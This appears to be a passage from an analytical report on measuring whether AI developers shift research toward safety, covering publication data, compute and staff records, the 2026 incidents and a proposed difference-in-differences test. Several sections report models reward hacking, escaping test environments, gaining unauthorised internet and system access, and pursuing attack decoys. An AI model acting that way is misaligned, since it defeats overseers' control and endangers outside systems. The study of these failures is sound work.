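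The companies' safety papers are concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and both subjects grew notably over the period. Only 4 percent of company papers, compared with 6 percent of university papers, dealt with high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, and universities published 53.

This pattern partly fits the commercial view of safety research. The study's definition of alignment includes making a model functional and helpful, which is also product development, and a company has little reason to publish evidence that its products harm users. But Strauss and colleagues also blame an interest in existential risk, which they think has drawn companies towards speculative future dangers and away from people using AI now. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might welcome the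 same concentration. The counts can't show which motive mattered more.

Citations are an even less reliable guide to a company's research. OpenAI's total of 17,709 leaves out about 13,000 citations to its best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, because the data include only an earlier version of the paper, with no citations recorded. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

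### When companies hold papers back

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They point to press reporting that DeepMind might be publishing less for competitive reasons, and to its growing responsibility for Google's Gemini products.

That explanation is plausible for companies with something to hide, but publications also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, even though the leading machine learning conferences accepted many more papers that year. The database may have been slow to add recent papers.

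If companies do hold papers back, they probably don't hold back every kind equally. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities, and publishes 80 percent of each kind. Outsiders see 8 safety papers among 80, or 10 percent. The laboratory then decides that its capability papers help rivals too much and publishes only 30 percent of them, but still publishes 80 percent of its safety papers. Outsiders now see 8 safety papers among 35, or 23 percent. The published safety share has more than doubled, though the laboratory still runs the same mix of projects.

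In general,

published safety papers ÷ other published papers = (safety projects ÷ other projects) × (publication rate for safety ÷ publication rate for other work)

The last term is normally invisible from outside, and even a modest difference in it can distort the comparison. The companies in the study published about 20 safety papers for every 100 other papers, and the universities published 14. If both groups did the same mix of research and the universities published both kinds equally often, the companies would only need to publish safety work 1.44 times as readily as other work to produce the whole difference. That seems quite possible, since a capability paper can help a rival and a safety paper can improve a company's reputation. The gap between companies and universities is therefore weak evidence that companies do relatively more safety research.

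Publication records can also understate a company's safety research. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of how people use a product may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation that a company would not want potential plaintiffs to see. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers might block papers about the failures its researchers had just started to study. Safety's share of the company's published research would then fall even though the company was doing more safety research.

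Counting safety papers as well as calculating their share helps somewhat. In the example, the count stayed at 8, so the share rose for some reason other than an increase in safety papers. If both rise, a change in research is more likely, although the company may only have started releasing work it used to keep private.

### Whose research is it?

Even when researchers publish everything, it can be hard to say which developer the work belongs to. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind leads 42 safety papers but appears on 107. Either number could reasonably describe DeepMind's contribution, though they differ by a factor of 2.5. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors would give a third number.

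The choice also affects comparisons between organisations. MATS, a fellowship programme for people entering AI safety research, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, lead the most papers, with 48 and 46 respectively. The largest contributors are companies if we count every paper with any author from the organisation, with OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The tracker credits a fellowship even when only the acknowledgements mention it, so a paper by a MATS fellow working with a mentor at Anthropic may count as a MATS paper. This rule is sensible for describing the field, but it hides some of the work that company researchers do.

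Strauss and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the companies and universities they studied wrote papers together. Yet other organisations led 65 of the 107 safety papers on which DeepMind appears. The difference may arise because Strauss and colleagues studied a much smaller set of universities. Mila was not in that set, so a paper by DeepMind and Mila would not count as a collaboration between a company and a university.

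Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from researchers with no recorded tie to organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, 5 of the tracker's 9 safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the tracker could retrieve had one, or 16 percent. The tracker misses roughly a tenth of affiliations, so the true share might be 17 or 18 percent. The rise in safety papers at conferences is therefore mainly evidence about researchers in general, and much weaker evidence about how a laboratory with a dangerous model divides its staff.

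Some contributors to safety research don't fit the idea of an exposed developer. They could be very worried about catastrophe, but they have no share price to protect or customers to lose. A volunteer who looks for flaws in a model contributes to safety research, but that work isn't in any company's budget. An independent group may depend on a grant, and Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the tracker's safety papers.

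Open-weight models complicate attribution further, because outside researchers can use them to write safety papers that would otherwise have been impossible. The company that released the model contributed to that research without assigning anyone to it. The total number of safety papers might therefore rise even if the company cut its own safety team at the same time.

Researchers also change employers. If a professor who studies interpretability moves from Berkeley to DeepMind and keeps working on the same problem, the company's safety share rises and the university's falls. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two would count the move twice, and analysts could mistake it for a response to danger. Tracking individual researchers would be more informative, because it would show whether they changed subject as well as employer.

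### Staff, compute and money

The best records for answering the question would be those inside the companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI research and of the consequences. Three could be adapted to measure the direction of research.

| Record | What it would show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
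| Researchers by team | How many people work on safety and on other research | Team names differ between companies, and staff numbers ignore work done by AI |
| Compute by use | How much computing goes to training, experiments, tests, internal use and customers | The proposed categories don't separate safety from capability |
| Compute as a share of research spending | How much weight to give compute compared with staff | It says nothing about safety by itself |

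Personnel departments already know who works on which team, so Chan and colleagues rate collecting staff numbers as moderately to highly feasible. Outsiders can estimate some of these numbers from LinkedIn. Deciding which teams count as safety teams is difficult. A trust and safety team, one of their examples, may spend its time on spam and harassment, while people on a general training team may work on preventing deception.

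A company could disclose everything Chan and colleagues ask for about its compute use and still not reveal its safety share, because the proposed categories, such as evaluation and experimentation, don't separate safety work from other work. A test for help with biological weapons and a test of customer satisfaction both count as evaluation. The company would also have to label each job by purpose. The software they suggest for tagging jobs as researchers submit them to a computing cluster could perhaps do this, though no single label would accurately describe training from human feedback.

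Looking at staff alone could be very misleading when most of the money goes to chips. Suppose a laboratory spends 90 percent of its research budget on compute and the rest on staff. Safety gets 10 percent of the staff but 3 percent of the compute. Its share of spending is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 10% = 3.7%

If the laboratory raises safety's share of the staff from 10 to 15 percent by moving people, safety's share of spending rises only to 4.2 percent. A newspaper could accurately report that the safety team had grown by half, but most of the laboratory's resources would still go where they went before.

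AI tools also make staff numbers harder to interpret. Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers and 900 others. If its tools double the output of the 900 but raise the safety team's output by only half, the safety team's share of the work falls from 10 to 7.7 percent without anyone changing teams. Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to speed up because progress is harder to measure. They also propose a regular survey comparing productivity gains between teams, which would give at least a rough idea of whether safety teams are gaining less than others.

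Some companies publish related data. Alphabet has said that AI generates half of Google's new code, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an internal survey on whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Both concern automation, and neither separates safety work from capability work. Companies have become less open about other matters. Chan and colleagues say that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they use for initial training.

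The law fills only part of the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of compute. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but these descriptions don't break down the research budget.

Companies have understandable reasons to keep these records private. Competitors can learn a laboratory's size and research productivity from its compute figures, and salary figures can cause trouble among staff. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report some measures to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals.

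Reporting only industry totals would protect the companies, but it would hide how each one responds to danger. Suppose two equally large laboratories each use 5 percent of their compute for safety. One has a frightening accident and raises its share to 8 percent, while the other sees a chance to catch up and cuts its share to 2 percent. The industry's figure stays at 5 percent and shows neither change. Researchers would need confidential access to each company's figures.

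Researchers would also need some way to check the figures that companies report. A company that reports its own safety share has a reason to define safety generously, and it could rename a team more easily than it could redirect one. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect data under a standard procedure. Such an organisation could apply one definition of safety research at every company, and it might be able to reconstruct earlier figures. Payroll records should show who was on which team before July 2026, and if the companies have kept logs of their computing jobs, the organisation could classify the old jobs too.

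## How AI companies responded to danger, and what would show that danger was the cause

Until someone opens those payroll and computing records, the companies' own announcements are the best evidence of how they responded when they came to see their systems as more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their responses in some detail, especially since July 2026. They moved staff, paused training, held back models and rewrote promises, and in a few cases began new safety research.

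### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said that such systems could lead to human extinction and that it had no method for controlling them. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". No accident had happened, so the company was responding to a danger it expected.

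The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fixed amount of compute while the company's total kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and spent the promised 20 evenly over four years, at 5 a year. If it used 50 units in total in the first year and doubled that every year, it would have kept its promise while safety's share of compute fell from 10 percent in the first year to 1.25 percent in the fourth. Safety's share over all four years would have been 2.7 percent.

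OpenAI apparently did not keep its promise to give the team 20 percent of its computing power. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never had anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One said that nobody had settled how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

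Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", which fits the obvious explanation, competition. But most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, took part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The team then had nobody with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. One source said instead that the shortage had been there from the start. The three views largely leave out office politics, which may have mattered a lot here.

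### Before the July incidents

In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company now promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This promise clearly expresses the competitive view. The company also set public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and expected many of them to need large company-wide efforts.

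Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's defences were too weak given how much attackers could gain from its models and systems. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new product features. Some researchers also left pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of data) or reinforcement learning (a later stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

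All of this began about three months before the incidents of July 2026, but it is easy to misdate because Anthropic described it on 31 August in a post about those incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed the engineers' move among the changes that followed the incidents, while eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly placed it in an earlier push. A dataset based on the ITPro article would wrongly record the move as a response to the incidents.

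### After the July incidents

In July both companies disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI stopped research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

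A separate slowdown began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's preparedness framework, a set of rules it first published in 2023, required the slowdown. Astra was not involved in the July break-in. In this case, danger led to a slowdown through a commitment that OpenAI had made before keeping it required any sacrifice.

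Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning, but did not disclose this at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic considered its guardrails good enough to prevent the behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic revealed its own pause, which was quite possibly already under way when the article appeared. A researcher who sorted the companies by their public statements in mid-August would have wrongly counted Anthropic among those that did not pause.

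On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Before the pause ended, the company said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and now trains frontier models without live internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that in November the company announced Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds.

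In its latest step, on 30 November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

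| Kind of response | Examples | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Anthropic trained a model on flawed tasks to study how misbehaviour develops (published August 2026). OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether models would attack the systems around them (published September 2026) | What some safety researchers studied |
| Security work | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers (April 2026). OpenAI isolated its research systems (from July 2026) and built Control Room (November 2026) | How well the companies contain their models and keep intruders out |
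| Paused training | OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days from 20 September 2026. Anthropic paused riskier reinforcement learning (summer 2026) and delayed pretraining (November 2026) | When more capable models arrive |
| Restricted release | OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities (September 2026) and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Who can use a model, and when |
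| Changed promises | Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on having a lead (February 2026). OpenAI called for safety documentation before training continues (September 2026). Anthropic began to wait 14 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones (November 2026) | What the companies have said they will do next time |

### The part that was research

Anthropic's experiment is the clearest case of new safety research in this record. Its researchers suspected that models learn to behave recklessly when training rewards cheating, so they deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that a model had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a higher score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

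This is close to the work on "model organisms" that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, so it is some evidence against the commercial view. But the result also helps Anthropic's reputation, since it supports the company's claim that its investment in cleaner training tasks had prevented worse incidents.

OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been running at the time of the Hugging Face break-in. It added decoys that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, pursued the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's better behaviour. Much of the research behind the improvement was therefore not new, which makes it weak evidence of how the company directed its research after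 July.

### Why a pause or a transfer to security is not enough

A pause redirects research only if the company puts the freed people and chips to a different use. Suppose the runs that OpenAI paused for two weeks normally took 20 percent of its research compute. The pause would then have freed about 0.8 percent of a year's research compute. Even if OpenAI had used all of it for safety experiments, safety's share of research compute for the year would have risen by less than one percentage point.

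According to OpenAI, many research jobs had to move to more secure systems before they could restart, and the company let safety and alignment jobs move first. This gave safety work priority, though perhaps only until the other jobs had moved too. OpenAI's account therefore supports a narrower claim than Heath's (2026) report in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources toward safety.

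A delay can also coincide with faster progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as Anthropic used to make in 12 weeks. That is a considerable loss, but the company would still be improving its models much faster than before.

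Security work could prevent a catastrophe by stopping the theft of a dangerous model or keeping the model away from the internet, but it doesn't clearly show that research was redirected. The 150 engineers Anthropic moved to security came from products, not capability research, and tightening access to servers mostly means applying known methods. The researchers who left pretraining and reinforcement learning are better evidence, though Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, and they may have gone back by the summer.

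The same problem affects the count of 100 or more employees who moved in November. It combines alignment and security, so the number now doing safety research could be 90 or 10.

A company can also use more compute for safety without doing more safety research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent in the 2023 pledge. If the monitored activity were 30 percent of the company's compute, the monitoring would need an amount equal to 6 percent of the company's compute, which is more than all safety research receives in Gan's scenario. Yet most of that compute would be used to run detectors, not to do research.

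### What each view would have predicted

If danger redirects research, developers should move researchers as well as engineers, and the move should last after the alarm has passed. Anthropic's April reorganisation fits this better than anything after July, because the company acted on its own assessment of danger before there was an incident to explain. The second transfer in November also suggests more than a brief reaction. But OpenAI's 2023 pledge is a bad precedent, since the company had plainly stated its fear of extinction and still gave the team far less than it had promised.

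The competitive view predicted Anthropic's February clause but explains the pauses less well. OpenAI stopped training without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to comparable standards, and it says that this hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If competition always prevented restraint, the company would have kept training. However, the pauses were short, and competition may allow only short ones. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" on the grounds that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

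Both companies then asked for rules that would bind everyone, as one would expect from developers in a race they find uncomfortable. OpenAI also published figures on how well its successive models predict text, hoping to give the industry a common measure of progress. This could help because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back more easily when they can see what their rivals are doing. But outsiders can't currently verify the figures, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that they are hard to compare between laboratories.

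On the commercial view, companies should have favoured work that protects their own property and reassures customers. Security, reliability and privacy fit that description almost perfectly. OpenAI also began selling a product in an area it had treated as dangerous, releasing GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity product that its *Safety* page lists under 5 November, a few months after limiting access to Astra's cyber abilities. The commercial view is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to stop work on most new features, although a company that sells to large businesses might easily lose more from a serious breach than from a quarter with few new features.

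So each view fits part of the record, but the record can't settle the matter because it shows only what happened. Showing that danger was the cause requires an estimate of what the same companies would have done without it.

### Measuring who was exposed

That estimate has to come from developers with less to lose, so someone must first measure exposure. Publicly traded American companies must describe their most important risks in an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports for words such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024.

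The search was accurate. When the researchers checked 385 matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. The weakness is that the measure counts any kind of AI risk. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and a company that warns it may fall behind its rivals in AI counts toward the 43 percent, even though that risk is a reason to do *more* capability research. Much of the wording was also generic. About 26 percent of the companies mentioned AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business, so they are hardly AI developers. More than three quarters of software companies mentioned AI both as a risk and as part of their business, so a yes-or-no measure barely distinguishes one likely developer from another.

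Companies' filings often omit the types of AI harm that actually happen. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents at companies that had filed reports both before and after the incident, and sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. In half of the cases, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democracy.

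We should expect this gap because the law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would care about. Harm to other people therefore appears in filings only if it is likely to lead to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company. This makes filings a poor measure of danger but a more promising measure of the developer's own possible loss, although they show only which types of risk the company named, not how much it stood to lose.

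Companies also rarely change their filings in response to events. Of 1,049 incidents of a type that the company had not disclosed beforehand, only 99, about 9 percent, were followed by disclosure of that type. About 1 percent of all incidents led the company to add something specific about the incident. Earlier cybersecurity research gives another reason for caution. Companies' warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

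The standard measure leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best-documented responses. Private companies don't file the annual reports it uses, and OpenAI was still private in September 2026. Anthropic went public only on 19 November, so it has no annual report from before July to compare with a later one.

Share prices react much faster. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They sorted American companies by the environmental, social and governance ratings investors had by the end of October. Shares in the bottom fifth did 2.9 percentage points worse than expected, while those in the top fifth did about 1 point better. The difference was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. Option prices suggested that investors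 grew more worried about very large losses at the badly rated companies. The same pattern appeared in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman.

The design is a good model for a study of developers, because the ratings existed before the event and could not have been a reaction to it. But Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies to study businesses that use AI, and they measured share prices rather than what researchers did. A developer's share price would also be difficult to interpret. Anthropic's rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay. Investors may have thought the company had become safer, expected rules that would hold back its rivals, or reacted to something else.

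A better measure for this purpose would probably come from inside the laboratories. One candidate is the fraction of each developer's computing jobs in June 2026 that let a capable model run code or use the internet. This fraction indicates how easily the developer could have had an accident like those in July, and because it dates from before the accidents, it could not have been a response to them.

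### A test of cause

With such a measure, the test is straightforward to describe. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 could serve as the event, much as the overdose scandal did in the study of CT scanners. Researchers would split developers into more and less exposed groups by their position in June, and find each one's safety share for a year or two before and after, from company records that an outside organisation had sorted under one definition. The difference-in-differences estimate is then

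effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (others after − others before)

The second bracket should capture whatever changed everywhere, such as cheaper chips or a new interest in the subject among graduates. With many developers and months, economists usually write the same idea as

safety share of developer *i* in month *t* = aᵢ + mₜ + β × (exposed × after) + error

The term aᵢ is a constant for each developer, which allows for Anthropic always doing more safety research than others. The term mₜ is a constant for each month, which absorbs changes common to all developers. The bracket equals 1 for exposed developers after the event and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect.

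Suppose that safety's share of research rises from 20 to 26 percent among exposed developers and from 10 to 13 percent among the others. The effect of exposure is (26 − 20) − (13 − 10), or 3 percentage points, but both groups' shares grew by 30 percent. Both calculations are correct, so whether danger appears to have redirected research depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or proportionally.

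A third measure, the number of safety researchers for every 100 people doing other research, gives a result between the other two. It rose 41 percent at the exposed developers, from 25 to about 35, and 34 percent (before rounding) at the others, from 11 to 15. By this measure, exposure had a small positive effect.

Which version to believe depends on what the exposed developers would have done without the event, and earlier years can help with that. Say that in the year before, the exposed group had gone from 16 to 20 percent and the others from 8 to 10. Both shares grew by 25 percent, and the formula gives an "effect" of 2 points in a year when nothing happened. Proportional growth would then be the fairer comparison, and the 3 points would be mostly or entirely an illusion. If instead both groups had been gaining 2 points a year, the 3 points would look much more like a real effect. (The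 direction of the result doesn't depend on this choice when both groups start from the same share, which is a good reason to look for such pairs.)

The same data could help separate the three views if the researchers also recorded what kind of safety work each developer did. An increase confined to security and chatbot filters would favour the commercial view. If developers with a comfortable lead responded and those with close rivals did not, competition would be the more likely obstacle. The best evidence that danger itself was the cause would be if the more exposed developers expanded research that no customer pays for, and kept expanding it after training resumed.

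### What could mislead the test

Very few companies train the most capable models, which limits what any statistical test can establish. In a study of six developers, two of them exposed to danger, there are 15 possible pairs. Even if the exposed pair had the largest increase in safety research, this would happen by chance one time in 15, or 6.7 percent of the time, so no result could pass the usual 5 percent test. With five exposed developers out of ten, there are 252 possible groups, which is enough to pass the test, but ten comparable companies would be hard to find. Collecting data every week instead of every year doesn't help much, because it only adds measurements of the same six companies.

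Fear also spreads from one developer to others. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents, and Axios reported that every major AI laboratory had disclosed cyber incidents by mid-August. If the comparison group reacts to the same news, the comparison understates the effect. In the worked example, if the other developers' 3-point rise was an ordinary trend, exposure added 3 points. If the rise was entirely due to fear, the event added 6 points at the exposed developers and the formula missed half of the effect. Comparing many degrees of exposure would help a little, and so would adding groups that never let models act on their own.

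Regulation tends to arrive along with the danger. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sued the company the same week over a series of incidents, and OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought nobody was forcing it to do anything, though he also argued that the access fell short of what Altman had pledged in September. Since two informed observers disagree about whether this one step was voluntary, it will also be hard to determine with a statistical model whether danger or regulation caused such steps.

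Dates help rule out some other causes. Anthropic's April transfer and OpenAI's first pause both came before the companies signed the accord on 29 September and before California's lawsuit, so they can't have been responses to the accord or the lawsuit unless the companies expected them. It would also help to separate safety work that a rule requires, such as testing before release, from safety work that no rule mentions.

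Because research takes time, publications can understate or overstate a company's response to an event. Superalignment published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one in December 2023, five months after OpenAI announced the team, and some of its members had already worked on alignment at the company. A study that counted research for only three months after an event could miss most of the response. Safety results that appear soon after an event, such as Astra's good behaviour, may come from decisions made long before it. Staff assignments change first, so they are the best place to look for an early response, but they can change back just as quickly. Surveys of Anthropic in March and August would have missed most of the April transfer, even though 150 people working for three months amounts to about 37.5 person-years.

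The hardest problem is that safety researchers find many of the dangers. OpenAI's own monitoring system detected the September incident. Suppose two developers each have 20 dangerous malfunctions a year, but the first has good monitoring and notices 15 while the second notices 3. Counting known incidents would make the first developer look five times as exposed. If it was already expanding its safety team, researchers using this count would attribute to the danger growth that was going to happen anyway. They might conclude that accidents cause safety research, when safety research was partly why the accidents were detected.

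The remedy is to rely on events that the developer's own safety staff did not discover. One candidate is an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute found while testing a Claude model and reported on 4 August. But Anthropic chose to give the institute that model, and a developer less interested in safety might not have.
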